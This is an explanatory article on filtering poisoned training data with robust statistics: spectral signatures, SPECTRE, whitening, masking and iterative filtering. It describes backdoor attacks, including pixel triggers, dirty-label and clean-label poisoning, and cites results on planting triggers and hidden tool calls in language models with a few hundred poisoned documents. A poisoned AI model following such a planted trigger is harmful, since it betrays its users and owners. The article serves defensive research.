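# Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Filtering Poisoned Training Data

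## Poisoned training data and filtering by robust statistics

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters a small number of training examples so that the model trained on them behaves in a way its owner did not intend. In one kind, the backdoor attack, the model works normally until an input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker picked. Robust statistics, which dates to the 1960s, is the study of how to estimate quantities such as an average when some of the data is wrong. In 2018 researchers applied it to data poisoning. They computed a network's internal representation of each training example, looked for the statistical trace that a group of poisoned examples leaves in those representations, and removed the examples responsible. Later versions first estimate what the clean majority looks like, using methods that tolerate bad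 data.

### A worked example of the attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that identified ordinary signs well but mistook stop signs with a special sticker for speed limit signs. Most later work uses a smaller test bed, the CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

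In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested an attack meant to make a network mistake trucks for deer. They took pictures of trucks, set one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed colour (the trigger), labelled the pictures "deer" (the target class) and added 250 of them to the training set. The network classified 92% of clean test images correctly, so its owner would not have noticed the attack. It also classified 89% of test images with the trigger as deer, a figure called the attack success rate. With 125 poisoned images the rate was still 63%, and the attack stopped working only at around 64.

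Anyone inspecting the data would notice a truck labelled "deer", but few people look through 50,000 images, and some attacks would survive inspection anyway. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, distinguish dirty-label attacks, which change the label as the truck attack does, from clean-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images really are deer, but the attacker manipulates them so that the network learns to associate the trigger with the class.

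Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker who has the training data and knows the network's architecture and training method, but does not do the training. Hayase and colleagues assume the same. The defender holds the mix of clean and poisoned data, can train on it more than once, and has no separate set of images known to be clean. Gu and colleagues consider a more powerful attacker, who carries out the training and can even set the network's weights by hand. Filtering the training data does not help against this attacker, who can do harm without poisoning any data the user can inspect.

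### Features, covariance and whitening

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations. The activations at one chosen layer form the image's feature vector, or representation, which has 4,096 entries in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues. Filters work on features because the signal in the pixels is too weak to detect, as Tran and colleagues found when they ran their method directly on the images. They attribute the stronger signal in the features to training, which leads a network to amplify anything that predicts the label, as the trigger does very well.

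The geometry is easiest to see with two features instead of 4,096. Plot each deer image as a dot on a plane. The clean dots form a long, tilted cloud, roughly the shape of a cigar. The mean μ is its centre. The covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

is here a two-by-two table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how far the two features rise and fall together. The matrix also gives the variance in any other direction: for a direction u of length one, it is $u^\top \Sigma u$.

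An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which equals the variance of the data along that direction. For the cigar, one eigenvector runs along the length and the other runs across it. Statisticians call these the principal components and rank them by variance, so the top one runs along the length.

Now suppose the standard deviation is 10 along the cigar and 1 across it. Whitening makes the cloud round. Turn the plane until the cigar lies flat, divide every lengthwise coordinate by 10 and every crosswise one by 1, and turn the plane back. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write this operation as multiplication by

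$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top,$$

where U holds the eigenvectors and Λ the eigenvalues. Infinitely many other matrices also whiten the data, but they differ from this one only by a further rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged.

Put a clump of poisoned trucks 5 units to the side of the cigar. Five units is nothing remarkable in a cloud where many clean dots lie 10 units from the centre. After whitening, the clump sits 5 standard deviations out from a round cloud. This whitened distance between the poisoned and clean means is the Mahalanobis separation,

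$$\rho = \sqrt{(\mu_{\text{poison}}-\mu_{\text{clean}})^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{poison}}-\mu_{\text{clean}})},$$

and here it equals 5. The formula needs the covariance of the clean images alone. The defender does not have it, and has to estimate it from data that includes the poison.

### Two models of contamination

To prove anything about such an estimate one has to say what the attacker may do to the data. Write ε for the fraction of bad points. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, every point comes from a mixture

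$$(1-\varepsilon)\,D + \varepsilon N,$$

where D is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the attacker likes. The attacker has to choose N without seeing the sample.

The other model is strong contamination, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The attacker inspects all n clean points drawn from the distribution D, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

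Strong contamination gives the attacker more power than Huber's model does, because the attacker sees the data before acting and can delete clean points as well as add bad ones. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an intermediate attacker who must choose the corruption before seeing the sample. Huber's attacker is weaker still, because the bad points must also be independent of one another. An estimator that works under strong contamination therefore also works under Huber's model.

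An attacker can gain an advantage by looking at the data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a defender can cancel this advantage by collecting a larger sample and running the same algorithm on a random part of it. For an attacker limited to the same kinds of change, the larger sample need only be polynomial in the size of the original, but their bound grows with the fourth power of that size, so it is of little practical use for a dataset of 5,000 deer pictures.

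The truck attack falls between the two main models. The attacker knows the training data but only adds to it, and *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) notes that security researchers commonly use "data poisoning" for this kind of attack. A clean-label attacker who alters existing deer images replaces points. Strong contamination covers both attacks, so it is the safer assumption.

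### Why pruning one point at a time fails

The obvious defence, discarding points far from the centre, fails when the data has thousands of features. It works reasonably well with one feature, where the median does even better.

If clean data with 4,096 features follow a Gaussian distribution with variance one in every direction, a typical clean point lies about √4,096 = 64 units from the mean, because 4,096 small deviations add up. Suppose an attacker places 5% of the points at distance 64 as well, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far from the mean, so a distance rule that caught them would also discard many clean points. Yet together they move the mean by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 units, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about 0.9 for the mean of 5,000 clean points.

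Diakonikolas and Kane use this construction to show that pruning can leave an error proportional to ε√d, where d is the number of features. Comparing each point with its neighbours can also fail. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) explain in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that all points are far apart in high dimensions, so an outlier's distances to its nearest neighbours can look normal. According to Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method known before 2016 either had an error that grew with the dimension or took time exponential in the dimension.

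The way out is to look at the points collectively. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie about δ/ε out in that direction on average. They then contribute at least

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance there. In the example this comes to about 205, in a direction where the variance should be 1. The top principal component finds such a direction at once.

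An attacker could instead scatter the bad points at distance 64 in random directions. They may then be impossible to tell from clean points, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel, so someone who only wants the mean can leave them in. Leaving them in is riskier for someone defending against backdoors, because the network will train on whatever points remain.

### From the spectral-signature filter to the robust filter

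Tran and colleagues turned this idea into a defence. They train a network on the suspect data and then take the classes one by one. Within a class they subtract the mean feature vector, find the top principal component v, and give each example the score

$$\tau_i = \big((x_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

its squared projection on v. They remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples they expect, and retrain from a random start. They called the trace that the poison leaves in the covariance a spectral signature. Cruder measurements did worse in their plots: the lengths of the clean and poisoned feature vectors overlapped substantially, and projecting on a random direction was not enough to separate them.

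In one attack on the "bird" class, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 74.2%. One round of filtering removed 375 images, of which 193 were poisoned and 182 were clean, leaving 57 poisoned images in the training set. After retraining, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on clean test images did not fall. So a filter can break the backdoor without hurting accuracy even if it misses a fair number of poisoned images and discards some clean ones.

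The method is still in regular use. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes it as one of two baseline defences against which researchers routinely test new attacks. Its weak point is the reliance on a single direction, which may have nothing to do with the poison if clean images vary more along it, and Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to repair that. Their filter has become the usual template:

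1. Train a network on the data as it stands, poison included.
2. Extract the features of every example in the target class. If the target class is unknown, do this for each class and look for the one that seems contaminated.
3. Project the features from d dimensions down to k. A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from about 5,000 images.
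4. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean points with a robust estimator, one whose error stays bounded when a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary.
5. Whiten all the points with that estimate.
6. Score each point by how far it stands out.
7. Cut the points with the highest scores, commonly 1.5εn of them, where n is the number of points in the class.
8. Retrain from scratch on the rest.

The spectral-signature filter scores points immediately after extracting their features. Adding projection, robust estimation and whitening between these steps introduces new ways to fail, since each depends on assumptions about the clean features. Other filters score and remove points repeatedly, or reduce a suspicious point's weight instead of deleting it.

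### How papers count the poison

Here ε is the number of poisoned points in a class divided by the total number of points in that class. For the 250 trucks among 5,000 deer, ε is 250/5,250, or 4.8%. Hayase and colleagues divide by the number of clean images only and get 5%. Tran and colleagues use ε for a number of images in their algorithm and for a percentage of the clean class in their results. Zhao and Wressnegger divide by the size of the whole training set and write the rate as ρ, the letter used above for the Mahalanobis separation.

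The first two conventions give similar values, but the third gives a very different one. If r is the ratio of poisoned to clean images in the class, then ε = r/(1 + r). The table shows the value under each convention for a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10. The attack leaves the 5,000 clean images of the target class untouched and takes its poisoned images from the other classes, so the training set stays at 50,000 images.

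| Poisoned images | Share of the whole class (ε) | Ratio to clean images in the class | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 250 | 4.8% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 9.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 33.3% | 50% | 5% |

A "5% attack" can thus mean that one in 21 images of the target class is poisoned, or one in three. Poisoned images are far easier to filter out at the higher rate, at least while clean images still dominate the estimates.

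The defender usually has to guess ε, and in backdoor filtering the covariance is unknown too. Kamath remarks that not knowing ε matters little for most estimation problems, but that the data may not determine the answer when the covariance is also unknown.

The success of a poisoning attack may also depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern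 in 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a language-model agent. No run produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

These are language models, and image classifiers may behave differently. If the pattern carries over, larger datasets help the attacker. With 50,000 deer in the class instead of 5,000, the same 250 trucks would make ε about 0.5%, and they would add roughly a ninth as much variance along their own direction.

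## When whitening makes poisoned points visible

Adding 250 trucks to the deer class changes the covariance of its features, and a short calculation shows by how much. Write Δ = μ_poison − μ_clean for the difference between the two means. The mean of the whole class is then μ_clean + εΔ, slightly off the clean mean in the direction of the poison. Around that point, the matrix of average squared deviations for the clean examples is

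$$\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

their own covariance plus a term for being off-centre by εΔ. The poisoned examples are off-centre by (1 − ε)Δ, so their matrix is Σ_poison + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Now average the two, with weight 1 − ε on the clean examples and ε on the poisoned ones. The coefficient of ΔΔᵀ comes to (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), and so

$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

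Tran and colleagues derive this identity while proving a guarantee for their spectral-signature filter. It holds for any two groups with finite covariance, Gaussian or not. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ, where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length, and adds nothing in directions perpendicular to Δ.

### Why the top principal component can miss the poison

Suppose the poisoned examples form a tight clump, so that Σ_poison is negligible. The top principal component of the class then points towards Δ only if ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² outweighs the largest variance of the clean data, whatever direction that variance lies in. The guarantee of Tran and colleagues has the same form. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and

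$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cutoff on the top component puts all but a fraction ε of each group on its proper side. At ε = 0.05 this requires a distance of about 11σ, where σ is at least the clean standard deviation in the widest direction.

Their measurements on two real attacks can be used to check this. Planes labelled "bird" moved the mean feature vector of the bird class by 6.2 units. The attacks needed 500 poisoned images to work, so ε was 1/11, and a shift of 6.2 implies that ‖Δ‖ was about 68. The poison term was therefore about 380. The largest clean variance, which is the squared top singular value of the centred feature matrix divided by the number of images, was about 285. For cars labelled "cat", the poison term was about 540 and the largest clean variance about 207. In both attacks the poison term exceeded the largest clean variance, and the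 top singular value rose sharply. The distances were only about 4σ and 5.6σ, while the guarantee requires 8.1σ at that rate, so the guarantee is conservative.

Tran and colleagues also tried to hide the poison's signal by merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which should vary more than either animal alone. Their filter still removed every poisoned car from that class in all eight runs. Extra variance in the clean data does no harm unless it exceeds the variance that the poison adds.

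It does exceed it in the cigar-shaped cloud of the previous section, which has standard deviation 10 along its length and 1 across. Let 5% of the points be poisoned, all at one spot 5 units to the side. The variance of the whole class is

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 along the length, and
- 0.95 × 1 + 0.0475 × 25 = 2.14 across.

The poison has more than doubled the variance across the cigar, but the top component still runs along its length. Every poisoned point projects onto the centre of that axis and gets the lowest possible score. Filtering out the top-scoring 7.5% of the points would remove only clean ones and raise the poison rate from 5% to 5.4%. The clump would have to lie about 44.5 units out before the top component switched to the axis across the cigar.

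### Euclidean length and Mahalanobis separation

The clump to the side of the cigar has ρ = 5. A clump at the same Euclidean distance along the cigar has ρ = 0.5 and lies where the clean points are dense.

One can define ρ without mentioning whitening, as the largest gap between the means that any projection can show, in units of the clean standard deviation along that projection:

$$\rho = \max_{u}\ \frac{u\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma_{\text{clean}}\,u}}.$$

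The direction that achieves the maximum is Σ_clean⁻¹Δ, which generally differs from Δ. If a clump lies 5 units along the cigar and 5 units to the side, projecting the data onto the exact Δ separates the means by only 1.0 standard deviation, because the spread in that direction includes much of the cigar's length. Projecting onto Σ_clean⁻¹Δ, which points almost straight across the cigar, separates them by 5.02 standard deviations. When two groups share a covariance matrix, Fisher's linear discriminant uses labels to find this direction, as Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher discriminant subspace*. They add that principal components rarely recover it.

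Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, describe the hard case as two parallel pancakes, each wide in every direction but one, lying face to face with a gap between them. A flat sheet would separate them perfectly, but older spectral methods required a gap that grew with the width of the pancakes, even though that width has nothing to do with how far apart they are. They also point out that for every mixture these methods could separate, some linear transformation of the data makes the methods fail.

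That matters for neural networks because their features have no natural units. If we multiply one neuron's output by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that output by 10, the network still computes the same function. This rescaling changes the Euclidean lengths and principal components of the network's features, but it doesn't change ρ.

### Whitening by the clean covariance

After whitening by Σ_clean, the clean data has variance one in every direction and the difference of means becomes a vector Δ̃ of length ρ. The covariance of the class is now

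$$(1-\varepsilon)\,I + \varepsilon\,\tilde\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\Delta\tilde\Delta^\top,$$

where I is the identity matrix and Σ̃_poison is the whitened covariance of the poison. No clean direction has a head start any more. In the cigar the variances become 0.95 along the length and 2.14 across, so the top component is the right axis.

If the defender knew the exact clean covariance and the poisoned points formed a tight clump, any separation would make them visible. In practice the defender has only an estimate of the covariance, so the poison term has to exceed the estimate's error. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) bound this error in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. The paper studies models trained on data from many separate clients, but its analysis also covers ordinary training. They assume that clean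 and poisoned features are both Gaussian and use a robust estimator whose error after whitening is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε).

The poison term is about ερ², so the factor of ε cancels from the comparison. With whitening, ρ² must exceed roughly a constant times log(1/ε), whereas the guarantee without whitening requires ‖Δ‖² to exceed a multiple of σ²/ε. If the poison rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the unwhitened requirement grows tenfold and the whitened one grows by a factor of 1.8. However, whitening requires more data, and the sample size in their result grows as d²/ε³.

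Wang and colleagues then apply the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a small change in a matrix can turn its eigenvectors. If θ is the angle between the top component and Δ̃, they find that

$$\sin^2\theta \le c\,\frac{(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi)^2}{\rho^4},$$

where c is a constant and ξ is a bound on the whitened variance of the poison in any direction. Doubling ρ cuts the first factor's share of the error sixteenfold. A poisoned group that itself varies widely can tilt the top component away from Δ̃, and Wang and colleagues assume that ξ is below one. From this bound on the angle they go on to bound how much poison survives the filter.

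### Masking

A defender might skip the robust estimator and whiten with the covariance of the whole class, including the poison. The whitened data then has variance one in every direction, so its principal components can't be ranked by variance.

Distances suffer too. In the cigar, the defender now divides crosswise coordinates by √2.14 instead of 1, which shrinks the separation from 5 to 3.42. For a tight clump the general formula is

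$$\rho_{\text{all}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\rho^2}},$$

and however large ρ becomes, this stays below 1/√(ε(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.05 the ceiling is 4.59. Moving the clump from 5 units to 50 raises the separation only from 3.42 to 4.57, because the distant points inflate the standard deviation against which the defender measures them.

| Treatment of the cigar | Variance along the length | Variance across | Top component | Distance between means |
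|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 2.14 | Lengthwise (wrong) | 5 |
| Whitening by the clean covariance | 0.95 | 2.14 | Crosswise (right) | 5 |
| Whitening by the covariance of the whole class | 1 | 1 | None | 3.42 |

The ceiling falls as the share of poison grows, from 3.48 with 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones to 2.12 when a third of the class is poisoned. In many dimensions, even a clump at the ceiling doesn't stand out. At ε = 0.05, a very distant clump ends up 4.36 units from the class mean after this kind of whitening, while a typical clean point in 20 dimensions is about 4.47 units from it.

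Statisticians call this masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates it with measurements of chemical constituents in 59 Italian wines. With two constituents, Mahalanobis distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance suggested three mild outliers. Robust distances, which use the mean and covariance of the most tightly packed part of the data, made eight wines stand out. With all 13 constituents, the robust distances clearly set seven wines apart, but the ordinary distances flagged none of them.

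Wang and colleagues use one counterexample to show that both shortcuts, skipping the whitening and whitening with the ordinary covariance, can fail. The clean features have mean zero and variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the variance is only δσ². All the poisoned points lie at distance a along u. Then ρ = a/(σ√δ), which grows without bound as δ shrinks to zero.

Without whitening, the top component is at right angles to u whenever εa² is less than (1 − δ)σ². The poisoned points then project onto the centre of the clean ones, so the filter removes clean points and raises the poisoned fraction. Ordinary whitening gives every direction the same variance, which makes the top component effectively random. Its squared cosine with u averages 1/d, so in high dimensions the poisoned points again project near the centre, whereas robust whitening lets the filter succeed on the same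 data.

The second half of the argument applies to a filter that scores points along only the top component. Hayase and colleagues tried ordinary whitening with a score that combines several directions. This method caught part of the poison in most of their attacks, but often much less than robust whitening did.

Ordinary whitening leaves the evidence intact in higher moments. Across the whitened cigar, the average fourth power of a point's distance from the mean is 6.3, against 3 for a Gaussian with the same variance. Becquart and colleagues describe a method that exploits this by comparing the covariance matrix with a second matrix of fourth moments. For two Gaussian groups with equal covariance, only Fisher's direction stands out. The fourth moment in that direction is unusually large when the minority is below (3 − √3)/6 of the data, about 21%, and unusually small when it is above, but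 the effect vanishes at exactly that fraction.

Brubaker and Vempala obtain the same information by giving distant points less weight and looking for a shift in the mean or the variance. Their guarantee requires a gap that grows with the inverse square of the smaller group's share, which is a factor of 400 when that group is 5% of the data. If the clean features have heavy tails, fourth moments are also risky because a clean direction can stand out in the same way as a poisoned one.

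### The effect on real features

Hayase and colleagues report that in real features, the poison often lies in directions where clean data varies little. They illustrate this with a two-way pixel attack, in which the attacker splits 250 poisoned images into two groups, marks each group with its own pixel, and puts both pixels on the test images. The poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones when projected onto the top two principal components. The features vary less in the plane that best separates poisoned from clean images, so the top components don't capture it.

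Splitting the poison into groups weakens its signature. If m equal-sized groups shift the features by the same whitened distance ρ in perpendicular directions, the largest variance they add is about ερ²/m instead of ερ². This added variance can easily fall below the largest clean variance, but after whitening it only has to exceed the estimation error to be visible.

Their histograms show this for a three-way attack with 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones. Neither the length of the feature vector nor its projection on the top component separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, and the spectral-signature filter removed none of the poisoned images. After robust whitening, the projection on the new top component separates the two groups, with values reaching about 15, whereas clean images should have a standard deviation near 1.

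Hayase and colleagues compared the robust covariance estimate with the true covariance of the clean images, which they could compute because they knew which images they had poisoned. In a three-way attack with 500 poisoned images, scatter plots of the top eight components showed the clean and poisoned images mixed together before whitening. Whitening with either the true clean covariance or the robust estimate made them separable.

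### When whitening does not help

Whitening doesn't help if the poison lies far out in a direction where the clean data already varies a lot. If the clump is 50 units along the cigar, ρ is again 5. Before whitening, the variance is 214 along the cigar and 0.95 across it, so the top component points toward the clump. After whitening, the variances are 2.14 and 0.95. The clump is 5 clean standard deviations out in both cases, but whitening has shrunk the gap between the two variances and added a covariance estimate that may be wrong. Hayase and colleagues ran the spectral-signature filter of Tran and colleagues, which does no whitening, on three kinds of clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images each, and it removed all 500 in each case.

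Even after whitening, distance from the mean remains a poor score when there are many dimensions. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) studies outliers that differ from the majority in only a few directions, and compares the squared robust distance of an outlier with that of an ordinary point. The average difference does not depend on the number of dimensions d, but the standard deviation of the difference grows as 2√d. With ρ = 5 and the same covariance in both groups, the average difference is 25. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 128, so an outlier has the larger distance only about 58% of the time. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 points with 20 outliers, the separation between outliers and ordinary points faded as d went from 6 to 25 to 50, even with a robust covariance.

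Whitening also doesn't help when ρ is small. At ρ = 1, the clean and poisoned means are at most one clean standard deviation apart in any projection, and a tight clump of poisoned points at ε = 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the whitened variance. This is less than ε log(1/ε) = 0.15, which sets the scale of the estimation error. At ρ = 5, the clump adds 1.19, well above that scale.

Hayase and colleagues may have encountered this case when they repeated their pixel attacks on other pairs of classes. In a three-way attack that labelled 125 dogs as cats, robust whitening and filtering removed one poisoned image. The attack success rate was 53% before filtering and 67% after filtering and retraining. They suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned features at an earlier layer than the one they examined. If so, ρ is small at the examined layer, and whitening would not make the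 poisoned images visible even with a perfect estimate of the clean covariance.

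## Estimating the mean by iterative filtering

Whitening needs estimates of the clean mean and the clean covariance. The mean is easier to estimate, and much of the method for it also applies to the covariance. We assume for now that the clean points have variance at most 1 in every direction, as they would after a good whitening.

The median would work for a single feature, but with thousands of features, taking the median of each one separately fails just as the ordinary mean does. In the earlier example of 4,096 features with 5% of the points at distance 64, suppose those points have the value 1 in every feature. Each median moves by only 0.066, but the 4,096 errors combine to 0.066 × 64 = 4.2 units, which is worse than the 3.2 units by which the mean moves. Tukey's median avoids this by considering every direction at once. For Gaussian data its error is of order ε in any number of dimensions,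 but computing it is NP-hard, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out. Filtering is a fast substitute that examines only directions in which the variance is suspiciously large.

### How the variance limits the shift

Suppose a fraction ε = 0.05 of the points lie at distance 10 from the clean mean, all in the same direction, and the clean variance in that direction is 1. The bad points move the mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. By the identity in the previous section, they also contribute ε(1 − ε) × 10² = 4.75 to the variance. The clean points contribute (1 − ε) × 1 = 0.95, so the variance rises from 1 to 5.70.

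The same calculation also bounds how far the bad points can move the mean. If they add less than 1 to the variance, they can be at most √(1/0.0475) = 4.6 units away, and the mean has moved by at most 0.23. In general, if they add less than 1, the mean shifts by less than √(ε/(1 − ε)), which is close to √ε. Spreading the bad points out doesn't help the attacker, because it adds more variance for the same shift.

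A defender who finds no direction with much excess variance can therefore trust the ordinary mean, without knowing which points are bad.

### The algorithm

The filter comes from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, a paper that first appeared in 2016. In its simplest form it repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points.
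2. Find the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and its eigenvector v.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise give each point the score (v · (x − mean))², remove or down-weight the points with high scores, and go back to step 1.

The spectral-signature filter of Tran and colleagues essentially runs this loop once, removing a fixed number of points. Repeating the loop matters because bad points may lie in several directions, and the first eigenvector may reveal only some of them.

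One way to carry out step 4 is to draw a random number between zero and the highest score and remove every point that scores above it. Another is to reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score. Diakonikolas and Kane note that reducing weights is deterministic but may take as many rounds as there are bad points, whereas the random threshold usually needs only a few rounds on real data.

### Why a round removes more bad weight than good

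The average score over all points is the variance along v, which is 5.70 in the example with bad points at distance 10. The clean points are centred 0.5 from the overall mean and contribute 0.95 × (1 + 0.25) = 1.19. The bad points are 9.5 from the mean and contribute 0.05 × 9.5² = 4.51, or 79% of the total. If every point loses weight in proportion to its score, 79% of the lost weight comes from bad points.

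With 5,000 points, a random threshold would remove all 250 bad ones and, on average, about 66 of the 4,750 clean ones.

This reasoning assumes that the clean points don't have large scores of their own along v. It also has to survive an attacker who deletes some clean points in order to bias the rest. The property that covers both is stability. A set S of clean points with true mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every direction v of length one and every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S,

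$$\left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'} v\cdot(x-\mu)\right|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'}\big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2-1\right|\le\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The two conditions require that deleting a small fraction of the clean points changes neither their mean nor their variance much. For a large Gaussian sample with variance 1 and ε = 0.05, the worst deletion for the mean removes the lowest 5% along some direction, which shifts the mean by 0.11. The worst deletion for the variance removes the 5% farthest from the mean, counting both sides, which lowers the variance to 0.76. Both conditions then hold with δ of about 0.11. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) uses the name "resilience" for a similar condition that restricts only the means.

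When the excess variance is small, the clean points account for most of the total score because they are so numerous, and removing points in proportion to their scores would remove more clean points than bad ones. Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by setting all but the εn highest scores to zero. Stability limits how much of the remaining score can come from clean points, because deleting any εn clean points barely changes the variance of the clean set. The bad points account for nearly all the excess variance, and once the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε, they account for at least half of the remaining score, provided ε and δ are small enough.

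The analysis tracks the filter over many rounds by counting the bad points still present plus the clean points missing. If the attacker has replaced 250 of 5,000 clean points, the count starts at 500. The count cannot fall below zero and no round increases it on average, so with probability at least 2/3 it never reaches three times its starting value, which is 1,500 here. The clean points therefore need to be stable against the loss of a fraction 6ε, six times the fraction the attacker corrupted.

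It remains to check the mean that the filter returns. Suppose the loop stops with a top eigenvalue of at most 1 + λ, and treat the remaining bad points as a fraction ε whose mean differs from that of the remaining clean points by Δ. Along Δ, stability keeps the clean variance from falling far below 1, so the identity gives

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \le \lambda + \frac{2\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

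The bad points shift the mean by ε‖Δ‖, and the missing clean points shift it by at most δ. The total error is of order δ + √(ελ), regardless of the number of dimensions.

### Error rates and their assumptions

The error depends on how stable the clean data is, and hence on its tails. Data is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. The table omits constant factors throughout and logarithmic factors in the last column.

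| Assumption about the clean data | Error caused by the poison | At ε = 0.05 | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 | d/ε |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Variance 1 in every direction, sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | d/ε² |

The estimate also has sampling error of order √(d/n). With 4,096 features and 5,000 images, this is about 0.9, much larger than the error from the poison in every row. With 20 features, it is 0.06.

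Under each of these assumptions, no estimator can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor, however much data or computing time it has. The first row can be checked with a dataset that has 95% of its points at zero and 5% at 4.6. The 5% could be poisoned and the clean mean zero, or every point could be clean, with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.23. The data is the same either way, so any estimator is off by at least 0.11 in one case or the other.

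For exactly Gaussian data the limit is lower, of order ε. An attacker who controls 5% of the points can make two Gaussians with means 0.13 apart look identical, so an error of about 0.066 is unavoidable. The error of Tukey's median is within a constant factor of this limit, while the filter's error exceeds it by a factor of √log(1/ε).

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, studied whether a fast algorithm could close that gap. They considered "statistical query" algorithms, which can access the data only through averages of bounded functions, each with a small error. Most known methods for the problem are of this kind, including the filter. The paper proves that, under contamination that can both add and remove points, no such algorithm can improve on an error of ε√log(1/ε) by any power of log(1/ε) in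 polynomial time.

The proof uses contaminated data that is Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, where its first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian. A random projection of the data therefore looks almost perfectly Gaussian, and a method that compares moments has to estimate roughly d^(m+1) of them to detect a difference. The paper also gives an algorithm that does reach error of order ε, in time about d^(√log(1/ε)).

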